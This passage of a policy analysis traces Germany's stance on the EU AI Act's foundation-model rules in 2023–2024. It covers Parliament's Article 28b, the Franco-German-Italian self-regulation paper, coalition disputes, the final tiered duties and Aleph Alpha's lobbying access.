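# Germany's position on the EU AI Act and its foundation-model rules, 2023–2024

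## The AI Act, foundation models and the German coalition

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The proposal dealt with how employers, hospitals, police forces and others may use AI, and on what conditions. From late 2022 the negotiators also had to decide whether and how to regulate foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can build into many applications.

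Germany, the EU's largest member state, complicated the negotiations twice. In November 2023 it joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models. That dispute concerned one part of the law, and the German government presented a common position on it. Negotiators still reached a deal in December, but for several weeks the government could not agree on whether to approve it. This second dispute involved much the same ministers but concerned the whole text, and it set the Free Democrats (FDP) against their coalition partners. It ended on 30 January 2024, when the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, dropped his opposition.

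### A law about uses

The Commission proposed setting duties according to the risk of each use. It wanted to ban some uses outright. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, gives the examples of social scoring by governments and toys whose voice assistants encourage children to do something dangerous. Its examples of high-risk uses, the next tier down, include scoring exams, robot-assisted surgery, weighing the reliability of evidence and checking travel documents at a border. Anyone selling a system for a high-risk use would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The seller would also have to put the system through a conformity assessment first, as the German federal government, the Bundesregierung (2022), explained to the Bundestag, the national parliament. Chatbots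 counted as limited risk and carried only minimum transparency duties, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vast majority of AI systems, including spam filters and video games, carried no duties.

It makes sense to regulate AI by use rather than by technique. In November 2023, the Christian Democrat Ronja Kemmer gave the Bundestag's digital committee the example of emotion-recognition software, which is sensitive when a security agency uses it but is also part of a health project in southern Germany that works with autistic children (Deutscher Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung*, 2023). A law that classified the software by technique would have to treat both uses alike.

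But the scheme works only if a product's purpose is known before it goes on sale. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, made that hard. Under the 2021 draft it was a chatbot, so its maker had to do little more than tell users they were talking to a machine. Yet the underlying model could also draft a letter, mark an essay or sort job applications, and the last two are high-risk uses. The heavy duties would then fall on whoever had adapted the model to that use, perhaps a small firm that bought access to it and could not inspect it, while the company that had trained the model and knew most about it might have very few duties.

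The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, had partly anticipated this. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, by Kohn and van Neerven (2023) of the law firm Taylor Wessing, traces the steps. The Commission's draft contained nothing on general-purpose AI. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, added an article that left such AI outside the law until someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. France, which held the presidency next, proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI meet all the high-risk requirements.

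The text the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's public release, left much of the detail for the Commission to settle later. In a motion to the Bundestag, *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), Germany's conservative opposition, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party (CDU/CSU), interpreted this as an agreement among the governments to keep generative AI largely out of the Act until the Commission had carried out an impact assessment and a consultation.

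### Model, system, application

This section distinguishes between foundation models, general-purpose AI systems and applications. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a foundation model, which the European Parliament defined in June 2023 as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, a product with a user interface, built around a model, that people can use for many purposes its maker did not specifically plan. If a software firm used GPT-4 to build a tool that ranks job applicants, that tool would be an application, a system with one intended purpose. The draft Act classified AI for selecting staff as high-risk.

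A single foundation model can underlie many systems and applications. Negotiators in 2023 therefore disagreed over whether the Act should regulate only applications such as hiring tools, as in its original design, or also models such as GPT-4.

Parliament's definition of a foundation model begins with the words "an AI system model", which blurs the distinction between models and systems. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion objected, with some reason, that Parliament's definitions of "foundation model" and "general purpose AI system" were too hard to tell apart, and that companies would not know which duties applied to them. In November 2023 the Commission replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" in its compromise text. The final Act kept the new name, as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes, so "foundation model" and "general-purpose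 AI model" refer to the same thing at different stages of the law.

### Parliament's Article 28b

The European Parliament responded to ChatGPT by adding a new Article 28b, "Obligations of the provider of a foundation model", to its position on the AI Act. Members adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Providers would have to comply with the article before putting a model on the market, whether they sold it on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

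Providers would first have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to test and analyse the model before and throughout development, using methods such as consulting independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. They would also have to check datasets for suitability and bias. The model would have to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how far people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and maintain them throughout its life. Providers would have to write technical documentation and clear instructions so that the firm with the hiring tool could meet its own obligations, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. The remaining general duties were to set up a quality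 management system, register the model in an EU database and work on its energy use.

Makers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to disclose that their content was machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data. The copyright duty, which drew much of the attention, therefore did not cover every foundation model.

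In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, Parliament argued that companies further down the chain have no control over how a foundation model is developed and are weaker than the company that supplies it, so a fair division of responsibility has to include the supplier. Parliament added that these duties did not amount to treating foundation models as high-risk systems. It also conceded that expertise in conformity assessment was lacking and that outside auditors were still working out their methods. In 2023 there was no agreed measure of whether a model's corrigibility was "appropriate", and much would have depended on technical standards that did not yet exist.

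*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, made a related criticism. It welcomed the new obligations as positive steps but found them short on detail and clarity. It also warned that applying all of them to every provider, large or small, might impede innovation and entrench the leading firms. Article 28b has no size threshold. Parliament's amendments define "large training runs" as those above a very high level of computing power, but the article does not use the term.

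In Germany, the CDU/CSU wanted such a threshold. In a motion, it asked that the documentation duties apply only to very large developers, named on a list according to clear criteria. Smaller models would follow the rules for systems that are not high-risk, and the copyright duties would be dropped. The CDU/CSU was worried about falling behind, and its motion put the American share of foundation models at about 73 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The Left party instead called for the government to have all foundation models classed as high-risk.

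Article 28b never became law. By late October 2023, as Kohn and van Neerven report, Parliament had given up on uniform duties for all foundation models, and negotiators were moving towards stricter rules for the most powerful ones. After the December deal, the European Parliament (2024) adopted a position on 13 March 2024 that replaced its June 2023 amendments, and the deal's rules for general-purpose AI models took the place of Article 28b. The Commission's procedure for evaluating these models and fining their providers entered into force only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

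### The trilogue and the election deadline

The Commission proposes an EU law of this kind, and Parliament and the Council must then both adopt the same text. Each first settles its own version. Their negotiators then try to merge the two versions in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. Officials prepare for these in technical meetings between sessions. The country that holds the Council presidency (Spain until the end of 2023, Belgium from January 2024) negotiates for the Council, but it can make only the concessions allowed by its mandate from Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU.

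The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a Spanish presidency paper of 28 November, listed twelve topics for political agreement at the fifth trilogue on 6 December, including foundation models. The presidency explained that the Council's Article 4b dealt with general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, while Parliament's Article 28b dealt with models before they became part of any system. It attached a compromise text and asked the ambassadors whether they could accept it and where they had "flexibility".

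At this stage, a government can still change particular articles. Once a trilogue ends in a deal, governments can in practice only accept or reject the whole text. Germany raised its objections in November 2023, before the deal, and the coalition quarrelled in January 2024, after it.

Negotiators had limited time because Europeans were to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and a new Commission would follow. Lawmakers had hoped to adopt the Act before the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Since formal adoption takes months, Kohn and van Neerven put the last realistic date for an agreement at around February 2024.

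The German government wanted to meet the deadline. Anna Christmann, the Economy Ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, told the Bundestag committee on 8 November that there was great interest in finishing within the current European Parliament's term, so that companies would have legal certainty. German industry took a similar view even where it disliked the text. The KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, criticised the Act's definition of AI on 26 January 2024 but asked whether the Act's failure might do greater damage, since delay could mean months of uncertainty. The deadline gave leverage to any large member state that threatened to hold out, but it also made carrying out the threat more damaging.

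### Three parties, three ministries

Three parties governed Germany from December 2021 to November 2024: the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD) of Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the Greens, and the FDP, a liberal party close to business. Their coalition agreement has a short passage on the AI Act, which the federal government quoted to the Bundestag in 2022 as the basis of its position. The parties promised to support the Act and a risk-based approach, to protect civil rights and especially freedom from discrimination, and to define rules on liability. They also promised to avoid "innovationshemmende ex-ante-Regulierung" (advance regulation that holds back innovation). An FDP minister could quote this last promise against Article 28b, which contains duties that a provider must meet before a model reaches the market, while a Social Democrat or a Green could quote the promise to support the Act against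 anyone who wanted to block it.

The three coalition parties differed more in emphasis than in substance on foundation models. At the committee meeting on 8 November 2023, Parsa Marvi of the SPD backed the European Parliament's demand that developers disclose their use of copyrighted training data. Tabea Rößner of the Greens wanted a balanced and flexible solution and praised the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP warned against overregulation, pointed to the code of conduct the G7 countries had just agreed, and thanked Christmann for the government's statement on foundation models. All three parties voted against the Left's motion. They could have agreed on a common position, at least as long as the question was only how strict the rules for models should be.

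The government had also divided the work among three ministries: Economy under Robert Habeck (Greens), Justice under Marco Buschmann (FDP) and Digital under Wissing. In a July 2023 motion, the CDU/CSU parliamentary group complained that Economy and Justice officially shared the lead while the Digital Ministry was supposed to conduct the negotiations in Brussels. It took this arrangement as a sign of discord among all three coalition parties.

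The motion cites the government's answer of September 2022 as evidence, but that answer does not support the complaint. In it, the government wrote that the Economy and Justice Ministries jointly led the negotiations in the EU's bodies until their conclusion. The Digital Ministry took part in the coordination among ministries and represented the agreed German position in the council of telecommunications ministers, which was responsible for the Act. Wissing therefore spoke for Germany there, but he was to present a position the ministries had already settled. The Bundesregierung's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), an answer from September, confirmed that the Economy and Justice Ministries were still jointly in charge.

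The opposition had stronger grounds for criticizing the discord itself. Germany had approved the Council's December 2022 position only with a written statement reserving the right to further changes. Since the government had to agree on a German position, it mattered that the FDP held two of the three ministries, including one of the two lead ministries.

Outside the government, the most frequently mentioned name is Aleph Alpha, a German developer of foundation models and a competitor of OpenAI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was chief executive at the time.

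The main dates:

- 14 June 2023: The European Parliament adopts its position, including Article 28b.
- 10 November 2023: Talks on foundation models break down, a day after Germany, France and Italy object to binding rules in a Council working group.
- 18 November 2023: The three governments circulate a joint paper that proposes a code of conduct in place of binding duties.
- 8 December 2023: Negotiators reach a deal on the Act, with binding rules for general-purpose AI models.
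- 30 January 2024: Wissing drops his opposition to the text.
- 2 February 2024: Coreper approves the Act, and Germany votes yes.

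## Rules for uses or rules for models: Germany's argument in November 2023

After the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the negotiators seemed ready to replace the uniform duties of Article 28b with a tiered approach, whose strictest rules would fall mostly on providers from outside Europe. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the Spanish presidency drafted this approach on 5 November. Every provider would have to document what its model could and could not do, and show that it had complied with copyright law. Providers in the upper tier would also have to register their models in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The draft did not specify which models belonged in the upper tier. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

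On 9 November, Germany, France and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models in the Council's working party on telecommunications. Parliament's representatives broke off talks the next day, reportedly two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German Christian Democrat MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. He said the following week that he would have put the Act's chances at that moment at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Accounts differ on who led the opposition. IAPP names France and Germany, whereas Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) says Germany and Italy came to support French opposition.

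The Council's voting rule gave Germany, France and Italy great weight. The AI Act needed a qualified majority, which is at least 55 percent of the member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The three countries have nearly half the population, and because a blocking minority takes at least four countries, they needed only one more to block the text. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news report of 21 November, therefore predicted that statutory rules on models would not get a qualified majority.

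### The joint paper

Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative on Saturday 18 November in a short, unofficial position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Their central claim was that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. The governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems but wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves through a code of conduct. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the Act would therefore cover ChatGPT but not the GPT-4 model underneath it.

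The scheme's one fixed element was the model card, a data sheet that developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. It would contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments' examples were the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Best practice among developers would determine the contents.

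The code of conduct could follow the principles of the G7's "Hiroshima process" and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act. An "AI governance body" could help to write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* took this to be a European body, although the joint paper does not specify whether it would be European or national. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer to the body, which should make suspected violations public. The governments did not require the body to check anything, and they gave it no express power to demand documents or test models.

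Sanctions would not apply at first. There would be an observation period "of a defined duration", but the governments did not say how long. If observers repeatedly found and reported breaches of the transparency requirements, and developers failed to correct them, "a sanction system could then be set up", after an analysis and an impact assessment. News summaries shortened this to sanctions after repeated breaches, which makes the scheme sound stricter than it was, because a developer that repeatedly ignored the code could not be fined until a sanction system had been created. The passage also mentions only breaches of transparency requirements, although the model cards were supposed to address security too.

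"Mandatory self-regulation" can be understood fairly precisely as a system in which every developer would have to publish a model card, but developers would largely decide among themselves what a good card contains. The pressure to comply would come from publicity and the prospect of later sanctions. This is stronger than a voluntary pledge, which a company can decline to make, but weaker than a law such as Article 28b, under which the legislature sets the content of the duty and an authority can punish a breach from the start.

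However, the governments made their own term less clear by citing Article 69, which concerns codes that companies apply voluntarily. Early press reports added to the confusion. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), using Reuters copy, described commitments that were voluntary but binding, and The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* said they would bind the companies that signed up. The joint paper contains no such rule and calls for a model card for each foundation model.

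### What Christmann told the Bundestag

Three days before the joint paper, Anna Christmann of the Economy Ministry had described the German position rather differently to the Bundestag's digital committee. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked how the government proposed to regulate foundation models. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Christmann answered that the government wanted to distinguish between developing models and applying them. Application, she said, belonged to the core of the AI Act. For development, the government wanted rules on transparency and "erster allgemeiner Informationen" (some first general information). She added that this went in the direction of Parliament's proposal, and that everyone agreed there should be transparency rules.

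Christmann's answer is close in substance to the joint paper, since a model card is a transparency measure. But Christmann spoke of regulation and rules, and mentioned neither a code of conduct nor a period without sanctions. Christmann may have phrased the answer loosely and already had the code in mind, or Germany may have made concessions to France over the next three days. The minutes are consistent with both explanations. In either case, what Christmann described was fairly close to the lower tier of the Spanish draft, which included documentation of a model's performance and limits.

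The ministries showed no disagreement in public. Benjamin Brake of the Digital Ministry told the same committee meeting that the government spoke with one voice on AI regulation. After the joint paper came out, politicians from both the FDP and the Greens defended it. Volker Wissing of the FDP told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the top league. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary at the Economy Ministry, said the paper balanced opportunities and risks in an area that was still technically and legally undefined (both statements are in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023)).

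### Does the risk lie in the use?

The joint paper gives conclusions and very little argument. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, had made a fuller case for them in written testimony for a Bundestag hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. The combined argument is roughly that AI does harm when somebody uses it for something, so the law should regulate uses. Duties on models would fall hardest on small European developers, and vague duties would also scare off customers and investors. If those developers failed, Europe would depend on foreign models.

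The rest of the argument depends on the claim about uses. The digital industry association Bitkom, which backed the joint paper, argued that a model's provider cannot predict or fully prevent the effects of the applications that others build on it. This is true, since the developer of GPT-4 does not know whether a customer will use the model to write birthday cards or to rank job applicants.

There is still a case for giving the model's developer duties. Suppose a small firm builds its hiring tool on somebody else's model, and the tool ranks women lower because of patterns in the model's training data. The firm can test its rankings and perhaps correct them, but it cannot examine the data or retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for binding rules, argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that choices about a model's data and design affect everything built on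 it, and that application developers can only partly make up for them. The institute also noted that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so a model is already a product in its own right. Some dangers, such as instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens, come from what a model can do before anyone has adapted it to a purpose.

So the premise supports keeping the heaviest duties for high-risk uses, but it doesn't justify exempting developers from testing for defects that only they can repair.

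Jonas Andrulis supplied part of the objection, even though he headed a German model supplier. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, he wrote that companies using generative AI in high-risk areas must be able to live up to their responsibility. For that, they need transparency about the AI provider's methods and the ability to understand and shape the environment in which the model runs. He argued that responsible use can hardly be expected if nobody can trace how an essential function reaches its results, or if the customer cannot run it reliably on its own infrastructure. This requirement would have suited a company that offered customers models to run on their own machines, but it was still a demand on model suppliers.

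### Who bears the burden?

Andrulis argued that a small company could not comply with Article 28b, then still a draft in Parliament. Assessing all the risks it listed would require in-house or outside expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection and medicine, at a cost Andrulis called unforeseeable. Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million by then, and Andrulis put OpenAI's funding three orders of magnitude higher. Andrulis also testified that large foreign companies could call for strict regulation because they had armies of lawyers to deal with it.

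Fixed costs weigh more on small firms, and Article 28b had no size threshold, but neither Andrulis nor the joint paper gave a figure for the costs. The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000 would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate assumed a single system with a known purpose, so it can't simply be scaled up to a foundation model, for which the duties and development costs are quite different. Binding duties would plausibly have burdened European developers, but the claim that they would cripple them had no figures to support it. Aleph Alpha was also better funded by November, when, as Kohn and van Neerven note, it had a funding commitment of $500 million.

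The tiered approach went some way towards exempting small firms, which is the obvious way to spare them the burden. The joint paper rejects tiers without giving a reason. According to The Decoder, the three governments worried that if the code bound only the major providers, mostly American, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and take their business elsewhere. This fits oddly with their other arguments, because if customers prefer a supplier that has to follow rules, then the rules have commercial value, and a European developer might gain from showing that it meets them.

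Industry's better objection to tiers was that nobody knew how to draw the line. Bitkom wrote that a model's size does not measure its risk. In a joint letter of 23 November, published by the European technology trade association DigitalEurope (2023), industry argued that "high-impact" models "cannot be measured". Table.Media reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had also written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation. A small model with the wrong training data can be more dangerous in a particular use than a large one. But a threshold based on a rough measure of scale can still keep small companies out of the strictest tier, because they cannot afford to train the largest models.

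According to *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, government regulation under the joint paper would mainly affect everyday applications and smaller businesses, while the few large companies that develop foundation models regulated themselves. The KI Bundesverband's members included both developers and deployers, the companies that buy models and build on them. In a statement on 30 November, it agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on applications, and it rejected tiers defined by computing power (German AI Association 2023). But it added that deployers outnumber developers and are often small. Without adequate documentation of a model, they would face costly compliance measures and a liability they could not manage. Many would therefore not use the technology at all, and European developers would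 lose customers. Those who did use it might prefer a supplier rich enough to indemnify them against lawsuits, which would strengthen the largest companies further.

This is the most damaging objection to the German position because it accepts the government's own aim. The association wanted European foundation models to succeed and concluded that their developers should have a short, clearly defined list of binding duties towards downstream firms. German business was not united behind the joint paper. The DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, took a similar middle course to the association. It opposed overregulation at the start of the value chain but also opposed releasing developers from all responsibility, and it did not want the G7 code to replace transparency requirements.

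### Vague terms and dependence

Andrulis had a stronger argument about legal uncertainty. He testified that the drafts contained many undefined terms and left the details to standards bodies and supervisory authorities, and after some years to the European Court of Justice. Customers were already anticipating the rules in contract negotiations, which raised costs before any law applied. Article 28b, with its "appropriate levels" of interpretability and corrigibility, deserved this criticism. So did the Spanish draft, which would have let the Act enter into force before anyone knew who belonged in the upper tier. The government had itself told the Bundestag in a written answer that requirements for general-purpose AI must be foreseeable, proportionate and achievable.

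But the code of conduct would hardly have been more predictable. An investor in 2023 would have had to guess what developers' best practice would require, how long the observation period would last and what sanctions might follow it. The remedy for vague terms is precise ones, and a short statutory list of the items in a model card would have provided more certainty than the joint paper did.

The argument about dependence started from the American and Chinese lead in foundation models, which the CDU/CSU had also cited. Andrulis feared that Europe would lose operational independence, economic value and the ability to put its own values into practice. Christmann, too, told the committee on 15 November that the government wanted the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe.

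Yet an exemption for foundation models would have covered every provider on the European market, and most of those were American. Daniel Privitera, who headed the Berlin centre KIRA, made this objection in an interview with Visser (2023) in *AI Act*. He argued that letting developers in the USA write their own rules would harm Europe, and that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. Andrulis himself attributed Europe's lag mostly to the capital and talent that American companies had accumulated over decades. In his account, regulation made it harder for Europe to catch up but had not caused the lag, so lighter rules could have helped European companies only slightly, and they would have helped OpenAI as well.

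### The letters of late November

The joint paper did not bring about an agreement, although Reuters had expected it to speed one up. An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", Euractiv reported. Voss publicly rejected it, adding that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. On 27 November another technical meeting ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe.

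On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that, if the Act dropped foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". The letter is quoted in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), an essay by a technology researcher in Karlsruhe who also campaigned on the issue. In *Help against watering down the AI act!*, a message to a researchers' mailing list, Bareis asked colleagues to sign a petition at the same web address that the essay links to for the letter. In the essay, Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory if there is no mechanism to enforce it, a question the three governments had left open. Bareis went too far in claiming that the proposal had no external check, since the governance body could have checked the model cards and was supposed to publish suspected violations. The Future of Life Institute doubted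 that the cards would achieve much in practice. Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and many developers already used them, so requiring them would have changed little, and they rely on developers' own assessments.

In a separate letter dated 26 November, Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, warned Chancellor Scholz, President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported the letter together with a poll for the campaign group Control AI. More than 80 percent of the 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage. The poll shows that binding rules were popular, although probably few respondents had a view on the difference between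 a model and a system.

### The model rules of December and the code of practice

The Commission had offered a compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper. It kept the tiers and took up model cards, but made them a duty for providers of general-purpose AI models. Models with systemic risk, which the Commission proposed to identify at first by computing power, would face additional monitoring. Codes of practice would help providers comply. Kohn and van Neerven noted that the text did not mention sanctions.

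The deal of 8 December followed this structure and made it stricter. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

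The Act therefore kept much of the model card's content but dropped self-regulation. Germany also lost on the tiers. The governments got something like their observation period, but with fixed dates. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

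Unlike the code of conduct that Germany had wanted under the joint paper, the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is backed by statutory duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties in the Act and demonstrate this in some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the systemic-risk tier. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported that the code was originally due in May and that technology firms criticised it as too burdensome and as going beyond the Act. The US government had formally objected to it in April.

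Whether the strictest duties would have reached Aleph Alpha is something one can estimate. A common rule of thumb puts the computing operations needed to train a language model at 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure corrects it. Luminous Supreme, Aleph Alpha's largest model in 2023, had about 70 billion parameters and roughly 600 billion training tokens:

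6 × (7 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^11) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23

Luminous Supreme's estimated training compute was about one fortieth of the 10^25 threshold. The exact token count matters little here, because a model with 70 billion parameters would need some 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, but based on computing power alone, Luminous Supreme would have had only the general duties.

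The German government could not have made this calculation on 9 November 2023, because the threshold was not yet fixed. The Spanish draft contained no number, and the Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria after the Act was in force. But Parliament was already asking for criteria in the Act itself, and Germany could have supported that demand and pushed for a threshold high enough to spare its own developers.

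## Aleph Alpha's lobbying: access and influence

Germany assumed in its November 2023 argument that Europe had foundation-model developers worth protecting, and in Germany that mainly meant Aleph Alpha. Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded the company in 2019, according to Europe Alternatives' online directory entry *Aleph Alpha*. Andrulis had previously sold a company to Apple and worked there.

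In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that lobbying by Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral AI had "tipped the scales" on the AI Act. It added that the two start-ups, together with the large American technology companies, had "successfully captured the policy-making process". There is good evidence that Aleph Alpha had access to the German government, much weaker evidence that it influenced the government, and hardly any evidence of capture.

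### Access, influence and capture

A company has access if it can put its case to the people who decide. Calendars, invitations and minutes are enough to prove it.

A company has influence if a decision comes out differently because of what the company did. Proving this requires evidence of a change, such as a ministry draft that changes after a meeting or an internal note that adopts the company's wording. It also requires some reason to think that pressure from others would not have produced the same change.

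Capture is a more serious charge, that officials have come to serve a company's interest instead of the public's. Supporting it requires evidence of influence and also signs that officials overrode their own assessment or shut out people who disagreed. A minister who adopts a company's arguments because they seem good for the country has been influenced but not captured.

The findings about Aleph Alpha come from LobbyControl, a German group. Its report on EU lobbying, *Brüssel im Fadenkreuz von Machtinteressen* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024), describes the group as an initiative for transparency and democracy. The website Corpwatchers, which announced the research, describes it as joint work by LobbyControl, Corporate Europe Observatory and the French Observatoire des multinationales. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory both campaign for tighter limits on corporate lobbying,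 and they have petitioned together for an end to secrecy in the trilogues. Their campaigning is a reason to examine their conclusions closely, but not to dismiss the facts they collected.

### Twelve meetings and a cabinet retreat

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Aleph Alpha, a start-up, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August, the government also invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers.

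LobbyControl also obtained the company's lobby papers, in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the application of AI models, not the models themselves. Andrulis had argued much the same in his Bundestag testimony in May.

Aleph Alpha's first entry in the Bundestag's public lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2023), is dated 17 August 2023. In it, the company said it lobbied on the AI Act and the government's AI strategy, and on support for start-ups. It said that it informed members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery, the ministries and members of the government. The entry is dated after the start of the period in which LobbyControl counted the 12 meetings, but this does not by itself show a breach, because German law requires registration only when lobbying reaches a certain regularity or volume.

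For 2023, Aleph Alpha reported spending between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying and using the equivalent of 0.35 full-time posts, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). That is about 14 hours of a 40-hour week, and the entry lists five people who did the work, including Andrulis. The first entry had reported 51 to 60 employees in lobbying, but it also named only five. The later figure is far more plausible for a company of this kind, and whoever filled in the first form had probably misunderstood the question.

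Aleph Alpha got a great deal of access for very little money. By comparison, *Byte by byte*, a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation written during the trilogue, puts the technology sector's EU lobbying budgets at €113 million. But registered spending and working hours are a poor guide to access, because an invitation to Meseberg costs the guest almost nothing. The ministers also had their own reasons to issue one. In April 2023, an internal memo in the Economy Ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject so widely. The ministry needed little persuading to meet the founder of a German competitor to OpenAI, since it wanted publicity.

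This is one reason why the number of meetings is weak evidence of influence. Ministers who already liked the idea of a German foundation model would have invited Andrulis more often, and the meetings would then be a result of their views, not the cause. Corporate Europe Observatory does not give the topics of the 12 meetings, and some may have dealt with start-up policy, the other subject in the company's register entry. It also does not report how often the same ministers met trade unions, researchers or civil-society groups. It made such a count for the European Commission, where 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior officials held in 2023, up to the time of the investigation, were with companies and trade associations. A similar count for Berlin would be directly relevant to the charge of capture.

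### Did the company tip the scales?

The claim that Aleph Alpha decisively influenced the AI Act is true only if the company changed the German government's position and the government then changed the Act.

The case that Aleph Alpha influenced Germany's position rests on two facts. The joint paper's central claim matches the position in Aleph Alpha's papers, and Germany objected to binding rules on 9 November, after months of meetings.

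The timing is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Governments had no final parliamentary text on foundation models to respond to until the European Parliament adopted Article 28b in June 2023. Every EU government was therefore working out its response between June and November, whether or not it was meeting a start-up. Almost any company that lobbied in those months could point to the same sequence of events.

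The similarity between Aleph Alpha's position and the joint paper is weak evidence of influence, because the idea of regulating uses rather than the technology was widespread. The Commission had designed the Act that way in 2021. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission, in words very close to the joint paper's, that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had argued the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. In the Bundestag, Kemmer of the CDU/CSU and Funke-Kaiser of the FDP leaned the same way, although the CDU/CSU would have accepted documentation duties for very large developers. The FDP, Wissing's party, hardly needed Aleph Alpha to make it sceptical of advance regulation.

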